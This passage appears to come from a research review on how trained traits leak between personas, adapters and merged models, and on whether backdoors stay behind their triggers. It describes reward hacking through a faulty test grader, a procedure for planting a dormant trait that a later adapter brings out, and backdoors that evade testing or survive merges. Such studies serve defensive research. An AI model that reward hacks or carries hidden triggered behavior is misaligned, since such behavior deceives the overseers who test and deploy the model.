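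An average score would hide such a collapse. The linear merge kept 92% of the refusal and 16% of the grading accuracy, and the 54% average could be mistaken for a moderate loss of both. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) recommends reporting the worst retention as well as the average because merging a refusal adapter with skill adapters can weaken safety.

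Averages also obscure a result in the largest comparison of merging methods for alignment. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained separate models to be helpful, honest or harmless, then merged them with 12 methods. On Llama-3-8B, the DELLA-TIES method raised the average harmlessness score from 59 to 79. The whole gain came from a test of whether the model avoids refusing harmless requests, where the score rose from 27.0 to 70.0. The score for safe answers, the other test in the average, fell slightly, from 91.2 to 88.0.

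Yang and colleagues also designed their own merge rule, RESM, which works on the main directions of each weight change instead of dropping individual entries. It had the largest overall gain across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on both models, 15.0% on Llama and 3.4% on Mistral. The rules that drop entries ranked differently on the two models. DELLA-TIES gained more than DARE-TIES on Llama (11.1% versus 5.1%) but less on Mistral (0.7% versus 1.6%).

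Most merge rules treat the adapters the same way, although someone adding a safety adapter to a finished task adapter usually cares more about preserving the task. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) first removes the parts of the safety adapter that overlap with the task adapter's directions, then merges the two. Some of the generic rules it compares left slightly less harmful behavior but reduced task accuracy more. The method also trains the task adapter under protection from the start, which leaves little harmful behavior for the safety adapter to correct. A merge of downloaded adapters would lack this advantage.

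## How a trait trained into one persona reaches the others

A trait can also spread without merging. The personas of a single model share all its weights, so training one persona can change the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example in ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

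The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Its system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses had.

The prompt accounts for some of this, since it asks for playful language, but OpenAI had also been accidentally rewarding creature words. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the answers that score well. One of OpenAI's scores was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words, and this score favored the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

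OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Mentions could still be heavily concentrated in Nerdy responses because they were already more common there. For example, if goblins begin in 1 of 100 Nerdy answers and 1 of 7,800 others (made-up rates with the right ratio), a tenfold rise in both gives 10% and 0.13%. A model chooses words by giving each one a score and converting the scores to probabilities, and adding a constant c to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about eᶜ. Training that raised the score of "goblin" equally under every prompt would therefore produce the pattern OpenAI saw.

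### Recycled answers

OpenAI thinks the habit also spread through recycled text. The reward made creature words more common in the answers that the model generated during training. Some generated answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given, and this made the model still more likely to produce the words. OpenAI found many "goblin" and "gremlin" examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

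Retiring the personality doesn't get rid of creature mentions once they are in the training data. Mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, but they rose again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality and had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

This evidence doesn't distinguish between the two routes. The reward may have changed weights that every persona uses, or recycled text may have carried the words from one persona to the others. Some other part of training may also have favored whimsical metaphors under every prompt. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would help to show which explanation is right, but OpenAI reports no such run. OpenAI's fix won't show this either, because it both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data.

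The case also concerns personas in one model, not separate adapters. If each personality had been an adapter on a frozen base, the Nerdy reward could not have changed the other personalities' weights. The recycled answers could still have ended up in the other adapters' training data.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of spread under controlled conditions. They propose that a model's default persona influences its behavior under every prompt, while local personas add behavior specific to each prompt. If so, training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default should change the default persona itself, and the new behavior should spread to other prompts. If the prompt evokes a very different persona, training should mostly change that local persona.

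In a small experiment that motivated the idea, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. Adding a system prompt with an instruction to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%. The model answered with the single word ACCEPT or REFUSE, so the experiment measured its stated decision and not actual help with harmful requests.

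For the main test, they trained 120 models: two base models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), four behaviors and 15 system prompts. Each model was a separate rank-32 adapter that saw only one system prompt during training. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", an amnesiac, an angel, a secretary and a string of gibberish. The behaviors were

- mentioning goblins in answers to ordinary questions,
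- reasoning briefly about math problems,
- praising and confirming a user's answer to an arithmetic problem, tested with wrong answers after training on correct ones,
- reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

Their narrowness score is a subtraction:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

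The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behavior. A Qwen model that learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, for a narrowness of 16.6 points. For brief reasoning, the score is the percentage by which answers are shorter under the training prompt. A score near zero can mean that a behavior spread to every prompt or that the model never learned it, so readers need the raw rates to interpret the score.

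Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt is from the default persona. They ran the model on 10,000 passages of web text under each prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token in a band of middle layers. They then took the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between that average and the average with no system prompt.

Training prompts farther from the default persona confined behaviors better. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 across the four behaviors for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. Rank correlations, less sensitive to a few extreme prompts, were lower at 0.60 and 0.47. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank training prompts by how well they will confine a behavior. Unlike the line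 that links a trait's rates on different subjects, distance does not predict a rate.

The correlation has a simpler reading. A strange system prompt is easy to distinguish from others, so a model may learn to tie a behavior to it whether or not the model has anything like a default persona. Most of the other test prompts may also be closer to the default than the strange prompt is, in which case distance from the default partly measures distance from those prompts.

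### Where in the prompt the behavior originates

Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to look for the shared part of the model. This method replaces some of a trained model's activations with those of the original model on the same input. If the behavior becomes less common, the replaced activations helped produce it. They patched one layer at a time, either at the system prompt or at the few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Those tokens are the same under every system prompt.

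In models that mentioned goblins only under their training prompt, patching activations at the system prompt greatly reduced the habit, while patching them at the shared tokens did little. The model trained as a helpful assistant mentioned goblins under many other prompts too, and its habit fell greatly when the shared tokens were patched but little when the system prompt was. Reward hacking depended mostly on the shared tokens, though the system prompt mattered more in models whose behavior spread less than in the others. In the helpful-assistant model, patching the shared tokens in one middle layer cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

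Half of this result is close to unavoidable, because a behavior that appears only with a particular prompt must depend on something in that prompt. The importance of the shared tokens is more informative, because a widely spread behavior could have depended on the user's question instead.

### Moving a persona toward the default

To test whether distance affects spread or is only correlated with it, Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance. Using the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as the prompt, they trained the model to imitate its own default answers to 8,000 pieces of web text. Then they trained each behavior under the same sentence. As controls, they trained the Nerdy mentor to imitate a different persona, and "Echo", a persona unrelated to the later training, to imitate the amnesiac. The table gives some of the resulting narrowness scores.

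| Preliminary training | Nerdy prompt's distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy mentor imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy mentor imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Imitating the default brought the Nerdy mentor closest to it and made every behavior spread the most. However, the unrelated control also moved sycophancy by 9 points and reward hacking by 7.5 points in the other direction, while hardly changing the distance. Differences of that size may therefore be noise or a side effect of extra training.

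The results in the goblin column fit the theory poorly, because the habit stayed largely confined to the Nerdy prompt even after the preliminary training had removed almost all the distance. The habit was also well confined before that training, at 61.9 points, whereas in ChatGPT it spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI used reinforcement learning and a much longer prompt, among many other differences. But the experiment suggests that training a model on goblins under a Nerdy prompt is not enough to spread the habit, and that something else in ChatGPT's training contributed.

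Training history is one possible explanation for how a trait reaches other personas. Zhao and colleagues trained models on a behavior with no system prompt, then continued training under one of three system prompts. When both stages taught the goblin behavior, narrowness was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. For reward hacking, it was 5.8, compared with 51.0. The raw rates show how much of this came from the second stage.

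| Training | Goblins, training prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Reward hacking, training prompt | Reward hacking, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% | 78.0% | 27.0% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

Much of the fall in narrowness reflects what the first stage had already taught under every prompt. But the second stage also spread goblins to other prompts more than it did alone. Without the first stage, goblins appeared in 0.4% of answers under other prompts after the second stage. With the first stage, the second stage raised that share from 46.4% to 68.0%. For reward hacking, the second stage added only 6.5 percentage points under other prompts, so that result is only weak evidence that earlier training affects how a trait spreads.

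Runs that taught two different behaviors avoid this problem. Training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points, even though the two behaviors are unrelated. The goblin training had also moved the second-stage prompts closer to the default persona. The size of the effect varied between pairs of behaviors, but a developer who has already fine-tuned a model under its default prompt can't assume that a behavior trained later under a special prompt will appear only under that prompt.

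### A shared core or a family resemblance

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found signs of a shared core by another method, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that often correspond to recognizable ideas. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, they compared the default assistant with four roleplay personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. In a middle layer, the assistant shared 44 of the selected features with the roleplay personas but only 7 with the story characters. Amplifying some of the assistant's features made roleplay personas behave more like it, for example by repeatedly offering help.

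The overlap is partly due to the prompts, because the assistant and the personas answered many of the same user messages, while the story requests were different. Danilov and colleagues also discarded features that were equally active in every setting, which could hide a core set of features common to all three.

An assistant can pick up a character's behavior from stories it is trained on. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, 100 of which featured a helpful character who responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who turned rude and in none with a user who stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

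The study then tested which characters' behavior the assistant picks up. In one set of stories, when someone tells a character not to do something, helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive characters start talking about crows. The assistant talked about bees more often than crows. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it picked up more of the dismissive characters' behavior instead.

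This complicates a hierarchy with the default persona at the top, because the spread of a trait also depends on how much the persona under test resembles the trained one. A trait trained into a sarcastic persona might be rare in the default assistant but common in another sarcastic persona, so a tester should include the personas most like the trained one. A narrowness score averaged over all other prompts would hide this difference.

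### Persona-preserving regularization

If training under one prompt changes the default persona as a side effect, a penalty on that change might keep the behavior in place. Zhao and colleagues call this persona-preserving regularization, or PPR. While the model learns its task under the training prompt, PPR also runs it with no system prompt and compares its next-token probabilities with the original model's:

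loss = task loss under the training prompt + D(original ‖ trained), with no system prompt

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For probabilities p and q over the possible next tokens v,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. A simpler version, which mixes the original model's default answers into the training data, worked about as well.

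Zhao and colleagues tested PPR with the training prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Behaviors trained under this prompt had spread widely. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the KL version.

| Model and behavior | Training prompt, ordinary | Other prompts, ordinary | Training prompt, PPR | Other prompts, PPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
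| Llama, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but the behavior also became rarer under prompts that PPR never used, such as a noir detective and a merchant. The shared default persona would explain this, but so would an account without personas. In ordinary fine-tuning, every example carries the same system prompt, so nothing trains the model to use it. PPR adds cases in which the behavior is wrong, which trains the model to make the behavior depend on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also used the penalty to tie backdoors to their triggers. PPR does not remove the leak completely, as Llama's reward hacking remained at 24.5% under other prompts.

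### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of the two models in D. Suppose the original model uses an exploit with probability 0.01% and the trained model uses it half the time. If we treat this as a choice between two options, D(original ‖ trained) is about 0.7, while the reversed version, D(trained ‖ original), is about 3.9. The reversed version therefore penalizes behavior that the original model almost never showed much more heavily.

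Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader called a function named run_tests(), which the model could define itself, and an empty definition earned the same top reward as a correct solution. The training prompt described an expert Python programmer. The model was then tested with that prompt and three others, one of which told it not to reward hack. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four prompts and the range of reward hacking across them.

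| Training | Average accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23.3–45.1% |
| PPR | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

After ordinary training, the model hacked in 53.6% of answers even when the prompt forbade it. A standard KL penalty, which discourages change under the training prompt itself, stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the improvement. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) introduces inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and removes the instruction afterward. This method can make a trait much rarer in ordinary fine-tuning, but here it stopped only part of the hacking.

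PPR removed nearly all of the hacking, even under the training prompt, where it applied no penalty. It therefore prevented the behavior rather than confining it to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the exploit less likely under every prompt, so the model seldom finds it during training or gets rewarded for it. If so, PPR benefits from the same sharing between personas that causes leaks. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples demonstrate the behavior directly, and the model learns it regardless.

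The accuracy result is weaker than it looks. With no system prompt, the model solved 43.3% of the problems both before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains came under the other prompts, where the untrained model had scored 37.3 to 39.3%. PPR therefore preserved an improvement that mostly brought other prompts up to the default level. It is unknown whether PPR would allow an improvement that requires the default persona to change, which matters because developers usually want training to improve the default too. The experiment also covers only one small model and one exploit.

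### Adapters trained later on an altered base

Separate adapters lose their protection from one another once somebody changes the base model beneath them. A researcher writing on an online forum deliberately built a trait into a base model so that it would appear only when a later adapter brought it out. The procedure reverses the usual roles of adapter and base:

1. Train an adapter on risky financial advice, which makes the model broadly misaligned, then freeze the adapter.
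2. With the adapter attached, train the base model's own weights on answers that express a love of owls.
3. With the adapter detached, train the base on its normal answers, alternating between the two kinds of training.
4. Discard the adapter.

The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then behaved normally. But when the researcher trained a fresh adapter on the same bad financial advice, the model named the owl as its favorite animal 91.7% of the time on average. With fresh adapters trained on two other sets of misaligned data, the averages were 74.2% and 64.2%, and the results varied more between runs. None of the fresh adapters' training data was meant to teach anything about owls.

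This is possible because a change in the base can have no visible effect until something else shifts the model's activations, much as two adapters that do nothing separately can together push a unit past its threshold. In an earlier version, the researcher linked an owl trait to an adapter that wrote in capital letters. The trait appeared strongly with a new adapter, a steering vector or a few examples in capitals, but not with a system prompt asking for capitals. Testing a base model with system prompts could therefore miss a trait that a later adapter would reveal.

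The transfer to other datasets suggests that owls became linked to misalignment itself and not just to finance. The transfer could also come from a similar answer style across the datasets, since format affects how far misalignment spreads. The results come from one researcher's work on small models with a trait installed on purpose, and they don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning leaves such a trait behind.

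The same method can make a base more resistant. The researcher trained an adapter on bad medical advice, then trained the base to keep the combined model close to the original on unrelated prompts. After five rounds, each with a new adapter, fresh medical adapters produced broad misalignment 11% of the time, down from 26%. Broad misalignment fell from 50.9% to 26% with financial adapters and from 21.5% to 8.9% with sports adapters, although the procedure used neither dataset. The rate of harmful advice within finance and sports stayed at around 90%, so anyone testing the model only with general questions would underestimate the remaining danger, as with merges that include a benign adapter.

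### Repeated misalignment and realignment

Repeated training could unintentionally leave similar traces. To look for them, Rao and colleagues trained their financial adapters on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. They also ran the alternating sequence starting with good advice. GPT-4o wrote a safe answer to each question in the dataset, giving them 6,000 matched pairs.

In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. About 40 good examples removed most of the misalignment, and another round of bad advice failed to bring it back. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again.

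They conclude that emergent misalignment and its reversal are both brittle and depend on superficial properties of the data. The evidence casts more doubt on the apparent immunity than on the misalignment, which returned once the lengths matched. The base model stayed frozen throughout, so deleting the adapter would still undo all the training.

Askin and colleagues found more encouraging results for a single repair. They misaligned three models with each of their 12 combinations of subject and task, then trained each misaligned model on good data from each combination. Misalignment was low after most kinds of repair, even when the good data came from a different subject or task. They measured misalignment after the repair, whereas Rao and colleagues' last round tests whether the repair survives more bad data.

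### Traits that travel through training data

Model answers reused as training data can pass on a trait even when no word in them reveals it. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a "teacher" model with a preference, such as a love of cats, writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes picks up the preference. Filtering creature words out of training data, as OpenAI did, would not stop a preference from spreading this way.

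Cloud and colleagues' theory assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, so training on the teacher's output moves the student in roughly the teacher's direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much training history the two models must share. They used 160-million-parameter Pythia models and counted a student as successful if it favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

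When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among the successes. When they shared initial weights but saw the pretraining data in a different order, 47% succeeded, with a median rise of 6.0 points. When both differed, 19% succeeded, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Using the same model for both also worked best in larger OLMo models, but there, sharing only the initial weights was no better than sharing only the pretraining data. Transfer therefore doesn't require a common starting model, but it is much stronger with one. Adapters for one base model share that starting point, so training one adapter on another's output is the riskiest arrangement.

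Subliminal traits can nevertheless be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. With a rank-32 adapter, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals under that prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning in Pythia under full fine-tuning, however, so it does not occur only with adapters.

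The wolf preference is a counterexample to the simplest form of the Persona Hierarchy Model. Nief and colleagues trained it under the language model's default prompt, from which it should have spread widely, but it appeared only under that prompt. Most of the effect depended on the word "Qwen" in the prompt. Turning the adapter on only at that word preserved most of the transfer for cats and eagles, and turning it on everywhere else produced very little transfer.

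## Whether a backdoor stays behind its trigger

The wolf preference became tied to the word "Qwen" by accident, whereas a backdoor ties a behavior to its trigger on purpose. That tie can still fail if the behavior appears without the trigger or if several backdoors in one model affect one another. Whether a backdoor survives a merge is a separate question, since one that never shows without its trigger may still work in the merged model.

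### Misbehavior without the trigger

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with the trigger as its system message. They did this separately for four triggers. They then asked each model general questions unrelated to finance under six system prompts: its trigger, the default, a generic assistant prompt and three personas. The table gives the misalignment rates after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with persona-preserving regularization (PPR), which penalizes changes to the model's behavior under its default prompt.

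| Trigger | With trigger, ordinary | Other prompts, ordinary | With trigger, PPR | Other prompts, PPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| Specific date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Rare persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| String of digits | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models were misaligned about two thirds as often without the trigger as with it. PPR cut the average misalignment rate under other prompts from 41.5% to 3.1%, while the backdoor stayed as strong as before.

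Saxena's experiment with formatting tags seems to contradict the results for ordinary fine-tuning. Every training prompt contained the trigger in both cases, yet Saxena's Qwen model gave no misaligned answers without it. One possible reason is that the instruction to use tags changed the form of every answer, which a random code does not do, so the model could have linked bad advice to that form. The models and training data also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

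Training on examples with and without a trigger can also confine a behavior to prompts that contain the trigger. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as proactive assistants that use a person's files and emails without asking first. The models then shared private information in unrelated situations, and their accuracy on a test of when sharing is appropriate fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models. In a backdoor version, the training answers were proactive when the prompt began with a trigger word and cautious otherwise. These models handled privacy normally on prompts without the trigger and leaked more when it was present.

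Even then, the model may respond to more than the exact trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied an adapter that flags malicious prompts, with a backdoor that made it label them harmless. The trigger was a citation of one internet standard from the numbered RFC series. Citations of other RFCs set off the backdoor 96% of the time on average, but citations in the same format to standards from other organizations did so only 17% of the time. The adapter had apparently learned to respond to the token "RFC" rather than to citations in general.

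The learned cue also varied between models. A small Llama model trained with the same trigger responded to the trigger's first word, "per", so almost any opening phrase that began with that word activated the backdoor. A tester who tries phrases similar in meaning to a suspected trigger could therefore miss the backdoor, and an ordinary user could activate it by chance.

A backdoor can also leave traces in a model's activations. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compared the direction associated with refusing requests in Llama-3.1-8B's activations with and without various adapters. One clean adapter turned this direction moderately away from the original, and five backdoored adapters turned it substantially further. This comparison can be made without knowing the trigger. But with only one clean adapter, it doesn't show how often harmless adapters would cause false alarms, and an adapter meant to change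 what a model refuses might well cause one.

### A constant push with a conditional effect

Wang and colleagues found that a steering vector can produce a backdoor, even though the same vector is added to the model's activations whether or not the trigger is present. They trained a single vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose the risky option when the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise, and added it at the last token of every prompt. On new examples of the same kind, the model chose correctly almost every time.

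They suggest that the steering vector changes which tokens the model attends to. In an attention layer, the last token has a query vector q and each token i in the prompt has a key vector kᵢ. The larger the score q·kᵢ, the more information flows from token i to the last token. If the steering vector changes the query by Δq, the score of token i changes by Δq·kᵢ. This change can be large for the trigger's key and close to zero for all the other keys.

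Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, including the trigger, all with equal attention scores, and the steering vector raises the trigger's score by 4. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the trigger's share rises from 1% to e⁴/(e⁴ + 99), or about 36%. If the information stored at the trigger happens to favor risk, the model chooses the risky option. In a prompt without the trigger, the scores stay the same and the vector has little effect.

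Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence for this. When they restored the original queries at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. But neither the steering vector nor an adapter trained on the same data passed the out-of-context test of whether the model could report having a backdoor.

This limits what anyone can conclude from an adapter that behaves like a steering vector. Adding nearly the same vector to every prompt may spread a trait widely, as it seems to do with caution or recklessness, but it may also create a behavior that depends on one phrase.

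### Remedies that leave a hidden trigger

Developers who try to remove misalignment can unintentionally give it a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* tested common remedies on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, first with the usual eight general questions and then with versions that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. For models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, the questions mentioned fishing or the sea. For models trained on insecure code requested for teaching, the user claimed to be preparing class materials.

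| Remedy | Model | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute poisonous fish recipes to 20% of the data | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| Dilute insecure code to 20% of the data | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Dilute insecure code to 20% of the data | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on 10,000 good chat examples after insecure code | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Present insecure code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

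Diluting the insecure code hid the misalignment most effectively. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the misalignment rates without the cue stayed below the limits in the table, but with the cue they were 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. A developer who tested the model only on the general questions would think that a little ordinary chat data had solved the problem.

Misalignment on a given question didn't always rise with the share of insecure code in the training data. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, for example, misaligned answers under the coding prompt became less common as that share rose. The study trained six models at each of three shares to check that this wasn't noise.

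The evidence against the other remedies is weaker. Three models were trained on good chat data after the insecure code, and each gave 800 answers, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers, all to two of the eight questions. The original model's rate was zero, but the result suggests that enough good data afterward removes nearly all of the problem. The teaching result barely appeared in GPT-4o, where the rate with the cue was 0.3%. The study also tested inoculation prompting, which can turn the training instruction into a trigger.

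*Conditional misalignment* suggests that a model can fit bad training data by changing its behavior everywhere or only in contexts like the training data. The original emergent misalignment experiments showed both changes. GPT-4o trained on insecure code was misaligned 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled the coding data. Adding ordinary chat data to the training penalizes the general change but has little effect on the change specific to code.

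PPR did much the same for Zhao and colleagues' finance backdoors. In both cases, training the model to behave well in ordinary contexts confined the bad behavior to contexts containing a cue. That is useful for someone who wants a persona's style to stay in that persona, but someone trying to remove misalignment has failed and won't find out by asking general questions.

Something similar has happened in more realistic training. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat data eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

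### Removing one of eight backdoors

If several backdoors in a model were independent, removing one would leave the others intact. To test this, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with eight backdoors. They planted all eight in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, while the Gaperon models already had two. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, and the backdoors formed four pairs:

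- continuing the text in French or in German,
- describing something positive or something negative,
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE",
- writing in capitals or in lowercase.

They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which that backdoor's trigger was followed by the normal continuation. As a control, they trained it on the same kind of text without triggers, and all eight backdoors still worked.

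In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any one of the German, capitals, or lowercase backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects ran in both directions. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged.

The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the main exception in every model. Removing other kinds of backdoor barely affected them, although removing them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behavior such as switching languages.

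The transfer also occurred between backdoors planted at different stages of training. Gaperon's developers had planted its French and German backdoors during pretraining, before Bouger and colleagues added the other six. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lowercase one. Removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

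To explain which removals transfer, they measured how much each removal changed the activations of every component in the model. For a backdoor b and the removal of another backdoor b′, they calculated

distance = Σ |d(b′, ℓ) − d(b, ℓ)|

Here d(b, ℓ) is the average change in component ℓ after removing b, and d(b′, ℓ) is the change after removing b′. Both are measured on prompts containing b's trigger, and the distance is summed over all components. A small distance means that removing b′ changed each component about as much as removing b did.

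Backdoors survived more often when this distance was large. The average rank correlation between distance and the backdoor's remaining success rate was 0.875 to 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.721 in the larger Gaperon model. While one backdoor was being removed, the other typically kept working until the distance fell below a threshold, then failed abruptly.

Part of this correlation is unavoidable. If a model stops answering the French trigger in French, some of its activations on that trigger must have changed, whatever made it stop. The distance also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could shift a component in different directions and still look alike.

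A more basic problem is that all the triggers had the same form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that removing one may have taught the model to ignore any sequence of three strange words. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed sentences survived and the other effects depended on the pair. But the results may not hold for triggers as different as a date and a persona.

### How much machinery backdoors share

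Studies of Gaperon's language backdoors examine shared components more directly. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) looked at attention heads, which move information between tokens, and found that the heads that respond to a language trigger largely overlap with those that determine the output language in ordinary text. This overlap would help explain why removing the French backdoor also removes the German one. The study compared only which heads mattered most, not how much each contributed, and other kinds of backdoor may work differently, according to the paper.

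*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Simple classifiers trained to identify the language from the model's activations still labeled the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers. The trigger's signal seems to travel separately from ordinary language information until the final layer, which handles both in the same way. Anyone looking for signs of French in the middle layers would miss this backdoor.

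*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) appears to reach a different conclusion. The researchers trained three triggers into one model, found that each worked about as well as it did when trained alone, and inferred that the triggers occupy separate regions of the model's internal space. But triggers can work side by side and still share components, so removing one trigger at a time is a better test of whether they are independent.

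Bouger and colleagues propose using the machinery that backdoors share as a defense. A developer would add known backdoors and then remove them, hoping to also remove any that an attacker had planted. Relying on this is risky, because fixed-sentence backdoors kept working after other kinds were removed.

### Backdoors that survive a merge

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) showed that a backdoor trained once into an adapter can survive merging with several adapters for useful tasks, with no further training. The merged adapters also kept the useful skills. People are more willing to download an adapter than a whole model from an unknown source, and the improved skills give them a reason to do so.

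Merging can also weaken a backdoor. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of a backdoored model with those of other models trained for the same task. Their main experiments used BERT, a small language model, to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They trained five backdoored versions, each with a different kind of trigger that made the model call a review negative. The table gives the percentage of triggered reviews for which the attack succeeded.

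| Model | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence pattern | Synonyms | Label-related words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 81.5 |
| Merged with one clean model | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| All five backdoored models merged | 17.3 | 4.0 | 20.6 | 37.2 | 48.6 |
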